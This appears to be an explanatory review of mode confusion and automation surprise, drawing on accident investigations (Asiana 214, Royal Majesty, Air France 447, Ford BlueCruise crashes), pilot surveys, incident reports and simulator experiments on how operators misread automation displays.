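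The crew survived the crash of Asiana Flight 214, so investigators could ask them what they had expected. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, selected a mode called flight level change. The autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the automation started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode labelled HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed.

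The autothrottle annunciation changed to HOLD, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The pilot flying believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, below its target of 137, and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control and had misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It found that the complexity of these systems, Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had made such an error more likely. A pilot who read the HOLD annunciation without knowing what it meant could easily have thought that the system was holding the speed. The NTSB also blamed the crew for not monitoring the airspeed. Someone who knew nothing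 about the modes could still have seen the problem from the speed display and the idle thrust levers.

### A degraded mode in small letters

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

The ship's autopilot steered using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's compass heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It still displayed a latitude and longitude in the usual format. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept treating these positions as satellite fixes, so the ship drifted off its route for more than 30 hours while its instruments showed it on course.

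The receiver gave two signs of the change. It chirped for about a second when it switched, and afterwards it displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for solution, meaning it had no satellite solution, in letters much smaller than the position itself. The officers knew what these abbreviations meant but said they had not seen them. Unlike the lamp at Three Mile Island, this indicator was correct for the whole voyage, but it was too hard to notice given the importance of what it showed.

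The officers regularly read positions from the GPS receiver but did not check them against the ship's Loran-C receiver, which was working and used separate radio signals from shore. They had also left the depth sounder's alarm set to zero. Late in the voyage, the chief officer saw a radar echo about where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and took it for that buoy. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. He had used the false position to work out where to look, so an echo that appeared there by chance seemed to confirm that position.

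The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, their training, and the design of the bridge equipment. These findings don't establish how much a larger label would have helped. The officers looked at the display often enough that it might have worked, whereas they could notice the chirp only if they heard it at the moment it sounded.

### A warning that stopped while the danger remained

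Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight control computers switched from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. In normal law, the computers prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. An aircraft stalls when air meets the wing at too steep an angle to keep it up. Alternate law does not have this protection. A message on a central screen listed the change among the consequences of the failure.

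The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A synthetic voice called "stall" continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at almost the same moment. The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, and the computers rejected their readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured airspeed had dropped below this limit.

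The stall warning could therefore be silent either because the aircraft was not stalled or because the computers had no measurement they treated as valid. In the terms of the formal analysis, the display looked the same in two states that required opposite responses. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could raise the measured speed above the limit and bring the warning back. A pilot who relied on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and raising it ended the stall. The aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

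The French investigators concluded that the pilots never identified the stall, but could only list possible reasons for this. The pilots may not have recognised the stall warning, may have thought it false, or may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. They may also not have realised they had lost the protections of normal law, which would be mode confusion in the strict sense. No cockpit instrument displayed the angle of the airflow directly, but the altimeter showed a rapid descent while the nose was above the horizon, which should have pointed to a stall. The pilots had seen several airspeed readings fail and may no longer have known which instruments to trust.

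The stall warning had sounded for almost a minute before it went silent, so the silence cannot explain how the stall began. It is more relevant to why the three pilots did not recover.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise is Ford's system for steering a car and controlling its speed on the motorway. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must always watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise struck stationary vehicles at night. BlueCruise had two modes with different icons. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel in one mode but could take them off in the other, which was available only on certain motorways and up to 80 miles per hour.

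In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling in hands-free mode at about 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that was standing in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen, which showed his navigation directions, for a total of four seconds. He looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

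The driver was probably right about which mode the car was in. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he told the police at the scene that BlueCruise had been engaged. Earlier on the same trip, the system had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and asked him to hold the wheel. Both times it detected his hands within two seconds. The NTSB concluded that he was distracted because he relied too much on the automation.

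The crash in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 killed two people who had stopped in the left lane, one of them to help the other. The Ford was travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. The NTSB estimated that its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. She told the police that the car was in "auto drive". She may have thought it could drive itself, or that may just have been her name for BlueCruise.

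In these crashes, the clearest misreading of an indicator was by the car's own system, which used gaze direction as a proxy for the driver's attention. A camera followed the driver's gaze, and the system gave an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road. A glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so in San Antonio the system classed the driver as attentive until impact. In Philadelphia, it recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield. When the NTSB had another driver sit in the same position and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, the system again recorded a gaze at the windshield. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, gaze direction failed as an indicator because it looked the same whether or not there was a problem.

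The cars also changed behaviour at higher speeds in a way the owner's manual did not describe. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors had never detected moving, when the car was travelling above 65 miles per hour. Ford told the NTSB that it did this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. This is in effect a separate mode, but the two icons mark a different distinction. A driver who had often seen the car stop behind slowing traffic could reasonably expect it to stop for a parked car too. But nothing suggests that either driver saw the stopped vehicles and waited for the car to brake, so the gap in the manual may not have contributed to the crashes.

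The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 after confirming that BlueCruise had been engaged just before both collisions. It later moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall, and at that point counted four crashes and three deaths. In June 2025 it still knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal, and asked Ford for more information (NHTSA, 2025). The investigation was still open in February 2026. By then the agency had said that the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speeds appeared to be a factor.

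The NTSB asked Ford to make the camera system add up short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and to make BlueCruise limit speeding. According to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Ford's reply is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because a system can work as its engineers intended and still fail to detect an inattentive driver.

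### What Ford learned before the launch

Ford's research provides better evidence of confusion. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (February 2026) draws on company documents from 2018 and 2019 that Ford had given to NHTSA.

In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a similar system from General Motors, on a motorway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if its automatic steering failed and the car left the lane. Four in five did not notice the first warning to take over, a flashing green light, though they noticed later ones. In 2019, Ford tested its own system on a motorway in California. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct cruise control button, and 60% thought that the car would return to the lane by itself. When Ford simulated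 an event that required them to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

These figures cover several kinds of problem. A driver who presses the wrong button and thinks the system is on has a false belief about the mode. A driver who knows the system is on but expects it to recover from a steering failure lacks mode awareness. Missing the green light is a failure to notice an indicator, which may or may not cause a false belief.

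Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had since improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of its alerts. It said almost all subjects in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive, and that it had found no sign of confusion among customers since. General Motors said the 2018 study did not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now were with it.

The replies are partly right. The studies involved people using an unfamiliar system for the first time, and the second concerned a product still in development, so the percentages do not apply to owners today. However, a driver who understands a feature after one supervised drive may not remember it months later when the car drifts out of its lane. The research shows that Ford knew about these misunderstandings before it sold the system. Controlled studies of drivers are needed to find out whether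 they persist.

### Telling confusion from inattention

Inattention and mode confusion can lead to the same accident. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the operators would have acted differently if they had known the true mode. The operators at Three Mile Island almost certainly would have, since a supervisor who suspected the valve had the line shut. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would not have steered by a position they knew was a day-old estimate. In San Antonio, the driver already knew that BlueCruise was in hands-free mode, so a sign showing the mode would not have given him new information.

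On Asiana 214, the pilot had a false belief about what the autothrottle was doing, and the crew also failed to watch the airspeed. The belief may have caused the inattention, because a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it. The same could be true of drivers who rely on BlueCruise. The NTSB's term "overreliance" covers both people who overestimate a system and people who know its limits but take the risk anyway.

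Drivers' statements often don't settle whether they misjudged the system's mode. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a woman inside. The driver told the police that the car's self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor. This resembles Degani's override of his cruise control. The driver may have believed that the software was still controlling the speed. He may equally have meant to press the brake, which would be a pedal error rather than a mode error.

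A crash near Toledo, Ohio, in May 2025 is even harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reports that the driver of a Ford pickup blamed a cruise control malfunction, and that his wife, a Ford engineer, told the company he had been unable to turn BlueCruise off. Ford said its data showed that cruise control and BlueCruise were both inactive for the last 20 seconds before the crash and that the accelerator was fully pressed. If Ford is right, the couple may have been confused about the mode, or the driver may have pressed the wrong pedal and looked for an explanation afterwards. Ford and the couple both have an interest in the answer, and the data that would settle it came from Ford.

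### Selection, hindsight and missing numbers

Because investigators study accidents, they seldom see crews who misread the same indicator and recovered. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and its operators worked out what had happened after about 20 minutes and shut off the leak. The core was not damaged. The case shows that some operators can diagnose a stuck valve, which someone who knew only about Three Mile Island might doubt. Two cases are too few to establish why the outcomes differed.

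Studying only accidents also makes ordinary behaviour look like a cause. The driver in San Antonio glanced back and forth between the road and his navigation screen. Many drivers probably do this every day and arrive safely. Estimating how much it raises the risk would require knowing how often drivers using BlueCruise look away for that long without crashing, which the investigation of a single crash can't show.

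Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In experiments published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who had been told how a historical event turned out rated that outcome as having been more likely than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. An investigator at Strasbourg knows that the two digits in one window mattered, but to the crew they were two among dozens, at a busy moment, on an approach that seemed to be going normally. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. It is easy to list afterwards the instruments that would have revealed the truth, as this section has done for each accident, but such a list leaves out those that would have wasted the operators' time.

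Accident reports also don't show how often drivers mistake the mode, since most mistakes end without a crash. For BlueCruise, the available figures don't even give a reliable crash rate. The NTSB counted 35 crashes that Ford reported to the regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Ford has since claimed one billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. But some of the crashes happened outside hands-free mode, so they can't be divided by hands-free miles to get a rate. The crash count is also probably incomplete, because Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

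The evidence is weakest on what the operators believed. The pilots at Strasbourg and on Air France 447 died, so investigators inferred their beliefs from recorded words, control movements and what the displays would have shown. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia survived, but the San Antonio driver declined the NTSB's requests for an interview, and the NTSB did not manage to interview the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB said it had no information about how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise, but wrote elsewhere in the report that a lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. It had evidence for this for the San Antonio driver. For the Philadelphia driver, it seems to have reasoned from how she held her phone, which it took as a way to avoid the alerts.

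Recordings are better evidence about the machine than about the person, but they can be missing. The main BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car recorded nothing of the crash, possibly because it lost power. To read the data from another computer, investigators needed Ford's help and a tool that Ford had to get from a supplier. The NTSB says that without this help it could not have determined whether the cars were in BlueCruise when they crashed.

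## Surveys and incident reports on how often automation surprises its operators

Accident reports don't cover flights on which automation surprised the crew but no accident followed. Researchers have tried to learn about those flights by surveying pilots and reading their voluntary incident reports. Most of this work covers automation surprises in general, including cases where the crew knew which mode was active but not what it would do.

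### The first surveys of pilots

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two American airlines that flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. Wiener gave volunteers questionnaires in 1986 and 1987, which asked how far they agreed with various statements, and received 166 and 133 replies. As Sarter and Woods read his charts, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that things still happened in its automation that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they didn't understand. These answers don't measure how often pilots were surprised, because a pilot surprised once a year and a pilot surprised on every flight could both agree.

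Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. Of those who replied, 67% said the automation still surprised them and 45% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods say these results basically replicate Wiener's, although the 45% is more than twice his figure. Experience may explain much of the gap, since pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the 737-300 answered more like Wiener's pilots.

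Of the 19 pilots who had flown another highly automated airliner, only 11% reported modes they did not understand, but 42% said the automation still surprised them. Although the group is very small, the difference suggests that knowing the modes does not prevent every surprise. These pilots may also have overestimated their knowledge, which Sarter and Woods think is easy to do with a device that gives little feedback.

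The survey also asked pilots to describe surprises they had experienced, many of which had little to do with modes. In 54 reports, the computer had rejected something the pilot typed, most often because three versions of the software were in use and accepted different formats. Another 38 concerned how the computer calculates and flies a descent. Only 28 involved mode changes the pilot had not commanded, usually a switch out of vertical speed mode because the airspeed had strayed too far from its target.

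One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction but left the planned cruise altitude in the computer at 31,000. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. They then started the descent, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

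Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. They soon mastered the basics, but in later sessions their errors and questions showed that they did not understand how the modes worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but have trouble applying this to an aborted one. These difficulties resembled those in the survey. Because Sarter knew the procedures and recorded the errors herself, the observations did not depend on the pilots noticing their own mistakes.

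Years of flying don't cure these problems, and *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation by a Boeing human factors specialist, offers some reasons. Airlines taught pilots the basics of a new aircraft's automation and expected them to learn the rest on the job. There they had no teacher and little feedback about the system's state, and the system was so complex that its behaviour could seem inconsistent.

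### Voluntary reports and official reviews

Pilots who report an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receive some protection from penalties. In one published report, a Boeing 737 captain describes a descent into Denver during which the autopilot dropped out of its vertical mode. The aircraft went below its assigned 17,000 feet to nearly 16,000 before the crew realised it. The captain disconnected the autopilot and climbed back to 17,000 feet before the point where that altitude was required.

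Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, describe a search of such reports from 1990 to 1994. Keywords such as "mode", "capture" and "flight management system" brought up 300 reports, of which the researchers kept 184. The most common problems were programming errors, mode transitions and insufficient understanding of the automation. In 62.7% of the reports, the problem affected altitude or speed rather than horizontal path.

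The 184 reports include more than mode confusions. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, had earlier called them all "mode awareness problems", but he defined these as any case in which the automation did something unexpected, failed to do something expected or did it in an unexpected way. That is close to the definition of an automation surprise, and the reports include typing errors and equipment failures. The share of altitude and speed problems may also be too high. Vakil and Hansman point out that controllers' radar measures altitude more precisely than position, so a pilot who strays vertically has more reason to file a report and claim the protection.

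American regulators have reviewed the subject twice. The first review followed a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, that killed 264 people after the crew and the autopilot had made opposing control inputs. In *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), an FAA team examined whether the way crews and automation interacted caused safety problems across the airliners then in service. The team read research and accident and incident reports, and met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. It often heard about automation "surprises", and about concerns over mode awareness on every aircraft type it examined. It did not estimate how often surprises or lapses in mode awareness occurred.

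The team studied errors and minor incidents because it found that traditional measures of safety often failed to show where the next accident might come from. It recommended that the FAA and the industry collect data on these precursors to accidents. But the team acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the journalist David Learmount, that economic pressures inhibit safety changes "when there is not a strong tie to an accident".

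The second review, by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint FAA and industry group, examined how safely crews used automated systems to manage the flight path. It drew on accidents, major incidents, voluntary reports and records from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The group made 29 findings and 18 recommendations, and treated mode selection errors as a separate category. The accident rate was then the lowest ever, and the group credited automated systems with contributing significantly to aviation's safety record.

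### Three surprises a year

The best estimate, from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, is that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year (de Boer and Hurts, *Automation surprise*, 2017). De Boer and Dekker used part of the same data in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) to compare two explanations of why these surprises happen.

De Boer and Dekker define a surprise as the result of a gap between what the crew expects and what the system does, a gap the crew discovers only when they notice strange behaviour. Their questionnaire asked pilots more simply about the last time they had wondered aloud what the automation was doing or how it had ended up in its current mode. The researchers recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' association, through websites and at briefings before flights. Half of those who replied had flown more than 7,500 hours, and 180 described a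 surprise.

Many of these surprises were probably slight. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, after which the aircraft may turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why it did this but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. In 90% of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude, and only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

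### Poor monitoring or normal sensemaking

One explanation, argued by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is that operators who have seen automation work well come to trust it too much and check it too little. As long as nothing contradicts this trust, operators become more complacent, until they lose track of what the system is doing. Even one failure may then reduce their trust considerably. The explanation assumes some standard for how well an operator ought to distribute attention, and its remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency.

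Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field explain surprise in terms of how people make sense of events. Pilots interpret what they see using their current understanding, and may overlook or explain away things that don't fit. When the mismatch becomes too large, they are surprised and have to revise that understanding. On this view, surprise is a normal part of working with a complex system that gives ambiguous information, and crews should practise dealing with it.

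De Boer and Dekker derived different predictions from the two explanations and compared them with the pilots' answers.

| Question | Prediction from poor monitoring | Prediction from sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a drop of 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 6 |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alerting system or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% said they did; 7% said an alerting system and 5% the other pilot |
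| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge |

They concluded that the answers fit sensemaking on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Their statistical tests show only that pilots did not choose the possible answers equally often, and neither explanation predicted an equal split. Experienced pilots may also have met so many surprises that one more hardly affects their trust.

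Pilots' answers about how they discovered the surprise probably reflect memory as much as monitoring. An airliner has two pilots, so if both were mistaken and one noticed first, the other should remember a surprise that a colleague pointed out. Apart from cases where both noticed at once, pilots should then name themselves and a colleague about equally often, but 89% said they had noticed the surprise themselves and 5% said a colleague had. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem, though they consider this explanation slightly far-fetched.

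The answers about causes are the hardest to interpret. De Boer and Dekker count "system malfunction" as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems seldom fail and pilots may call unexpected behavior a malfunction. But surprises are also rare. The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in 112 flights. A minor malfunction once in about 180 flights would account for 63% of the surprises. The survey does not show how many of the reported malfunctions were real.

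The comparison also mixes two kinds of percentage. De Boer and Dekker report that 38 pilots, or 12%, blamed too much trust, but pilots could name several causes, and the 12% is a share of the 315 causes they named. As a share of the 180 surprises, it is 21%. The 19% for lack of knowledge appears to be a share of surprises. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often. When asked about surprises in general, however, they scored lack of knowledge slightly higher than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 6.

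De Boer and Dekker also object to terms such as "complacency" because they think these explain nothing and blame the operator. The objection is fair because anyone can call a crew complacent after it has missed something. But poor monitoring and poor understanding are hard to separate. Mumaw calls monitoring "intimately tied" to knowledge of how the system behaves, and a pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to check whether it has. The survey is compatible with the sensemaking explanation, but it does little to rule out poor monitoring as another cause of many surprises.

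### Why surprises can be common, mostly harmless and sometimes deadly

Mode confusion looks deadly in accident reports, but the surprises in the Dutch survey seem like a minor nuisance. Both can be accurate if few surprises happen when the crew has little time or room to recover. The 737 near Denver was about a thousand feet too low, but still high enough for the captain to notice and climb back. The Airbus at Bangalore was on final approach with its engines at idle, so a few seconds' delay mattered far more.

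A survey could miss rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 pilots have three surprises a year each, and that one surprise in 100,000 leads to a fatal accident. There would be three such accidents a year, but a survey that collected 180 surprises would have less than one chance in 500 of including one, even if the pilots involved had survived to answer. The single case of damage in the Dutch survey is therefore very weak evidence about the risk of a crash.

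The average surprise may also be a poor guide to the dangerous ones. Sarter and Woods note that pilots switch between levels of automation mostly while climbing and descending, when they are busiest. Six of the pilots they surveyed reported being unable to get out of the approach mode, which happens fairly close to the ground. In one case, a controller told the crew to stop descending and turn left by 90 degrees, but the autopilot accepted neither the altitude mode nor the heading mode they selected. The crew had little time, but they knew something was wrong and solved it simply by switching off all the automation and flying the aircraft themselves.

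### What self-reports leave out

Voluntary incident reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported and the reports don't show how many flights passed without such an event. If the number of reports doubles, pilots may be having twice as many problems or may just be more willing to report them. The Dutch estimate is a rate per pilot per year, but De Boer and Dekker say that voluntary participation may have biased it. The same concern applies to Sarter and Woods's survey, because only 15% of the pilots they wrote to replied.

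People remember striking events better than minor ones. The Dutch questionnaire asked pilots about their last surprise, which should prevent them from picking the most dramatic one. But they may have forgotten a later surprise that puzzled them only for a moment. Such forgetting would make surprises seem rarer and more serious than they are.

Pilots cannot report a mode confusion they never discovered. The American research organisation MITRE quotes an analysis that found a lack of mode awareness in 6% of incident and accident reports. The analysts had expected more, and suggested that people find it difficult to report what they were not aware of. The Dutch survey has the same limit because it defines a surprise as beginning when the crew notices something strange.

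Surprises and mode confusions only partly overlap, so a rate of three surprises a year doesn't give even a minimum rate for mode confusion. Observers in the cockpit can catch some errors that the crew misses, but they have to guess what pilots believe from what they do. In a simulator, a researcher who knows the true mode can ask pilots which mode they think the system is in.

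## Simulator experiments on whether pilots notice and understand mode indications

A simulator also lets researchers stage situations that pilots seldom meet on real flights. Sarter and Woods used one to follow up their survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in a trainer that had the real instruments but no motion. Fourteen had already flown the 737-300 for their airline, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what each pilot did. During quiet parts of the flight, the experimenters also asked pilots what the automation would do next, or how they would handle an event there was no time to simulate.

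Most pilots managed the routine tasks, and fewer than six had trouble changing the route, entering a holding pattern or setting up an approach. They found unusual situations much harder.

### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

At the start of a takeoff in the 737-300, the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward and presses a button on them. The autothrottle then moves the levers to takeoff thrust, and the annunciation changes to "N1", a measure of engine speed. In this mode the autothrottle keeps driving the levers towards takeoff thrust, so if the pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. At 64 knots the annunciation changes to "THR HOLD" (throttle hold), and the pilot can then move the levers freely. To stop the aircraft below 64 knots, the pilot therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back.

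Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the levers back, apply reverse thrust and brake, which would have been correct above 64 knots but was a mode error at 40. The other four said they would disconnect the autothrottle, but one thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed on.

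When the experimenters asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 pilots realised that they had left out a step. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that the two would do this in a real abort, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has little reason to hold them.

The three pilots who remembered the autothrottle only when prompted had inert knowledge, which people can recite but fail to apply when a situation calls for it. Sarter and Woods judged that another 13 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Those 13 needed to learn the rule, while the other three needed practice in using it. This is why Sarter and Woods wanted airlines to teach such facts in the flight situations where they matter.

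The question tested what pilots planned to do, and none of them actually aborted a takeoff. A pilot who did would probably have a hand on the levers when the levers began to move, so some of the 16 might have caught the error quickly.

### Predicting annunciations and leaving the approach mode

The experimenters also asked which annunciations the pilots expected to see during the takeoff roll. Five pilots named both "N1" and "THR HOLD", 12 named only one, and three named neither. These annunciations are supposed to help pilots check that the automation is working as expected, but a pilot who doesn't know which one should come next is unlikely to notice that it is missing or wrong.

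Pilots knew even less about the go-around mode, which helps them abandon a landing and climb away. It becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this, and eight knew it depended on altitude but could not remember the figure. Three thought it depended on capturing the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and four did not know.

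Six pilots in their survey had reported being unable to get out of the approach mode, and the experiment suggests why. Once the autopilot has captured the radio beams, a 737-300 pilot can leave this mode only by pressing the go-around buttons, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retuning a radio. The experimenters asked what the pilots would do if a controller told them to change heading and altitude to avoid another aircraft, which would leave no time to try several methods. Three pilots named all three methods, three named two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not, such as pressing the approach button again. In their discussion, Sarter and Woods say that 14 pilots suggested an ineffective method, perhaps because they include the seven who knew no working one.

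Some pilots made errors during the flight as well as giving wrong answers. Eight of them, including five of the 14 with experience on the type, engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the panel. The autopilot kept the aircraft level, and the pilots were surprised that it did not descend.

Later, at about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the experimenters switched off the glideslope. The glideslope indicator and the flight director's steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely, but an aircraft descending from 3,000 feet at 800 feet per minute reaches the ground in less than four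 minutes. They concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to show a fault. The MD-88 autopilot that Rushby analysed had the same weakness, since the only sign that capture had been disarmed was a missing word.

The pilots also seemed to overestimate their knowledge. In the survey, fewer than half had said that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand, yet 16 of the 20 in the simulator gave the wrong procedure for the aborted takeoff. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Pilots who stick to a few familiar methods can miss such gaps. Sarter and Woods had built the flight around problems from their earlier research, however, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the pilots. The failure rates show how pilots cope with difficult cases and can't be read as error rates in ordinary flying.

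### False annunciations on a 747 display

In an experiment published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens showed pilots some false annunciations to see who would notice, whereas all the annunciations in the 737 experiment were true. Mumaw described the set-up in the presentation in which he discussed training. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each made a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. Equipment tracked where the pilots looked, and after the flight they took a test of their mental model of the automation.

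At three points, the experimenters replaced an annunciation with the name of a mode that would not normally appear at that stage of the flight. Two of the false labels concerned the pitch mode and one the autothrottle. Nothing else changed, including how the aircraft flew. In a review for the FAA, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) reports that 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the annunciations each time. Only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the label was inappropriate, which is one detection in 60 opportunities, or one in the 30 to 36 cases where the pilot looked.

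A false label tests whether pilots read the annunciations, because the aircraft's behaviour gives no other clue. But the researchers had to judge from outward reactions whether a pilot had noticed. A pilot might have seen the odd label, found the speed and altitude normal, and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. Pilots also have little reason to look for false annunciations, which they would rarely encounter in service.

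Another event on the same flight is harder to explain away, because the annunciation was correct and had consequences. The 747's vertical navigation mode, VNAV, has several submodes. In VNAV PTH (path), the aircraft follows the programmed vertical path and starts its descent at the planned point. In VNAV ALT (altitude), it stays level past that point unless the pilot intervenes. When the pilots entered a revised cruise altitude, the automation changed from VNAV PTH to VNAV ALT.

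Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were back in VNAV PTH before the descent point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why. The nine may not have known which submode was active, or they may have read the label correctly without understanding how that submode affects the aircraft. Their eye movements would look the same either way.

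### How often pilots look at the annunciations

Pilots in the 747 experiment spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciations. Each glance lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. In a one-hour flight, 2.5% is 90 seconds, enough for about 225 0.40-second glances, or one every 16 seconds, which sounds less like neglect than the percentage does. The glances must have been unevenly spread, though, because eight to ten pilots did not look at the annunciations at all in response to each false label. Sarter suggests that the glances may be short because the labels are easy to read or because pilots rely more on the other instruments.

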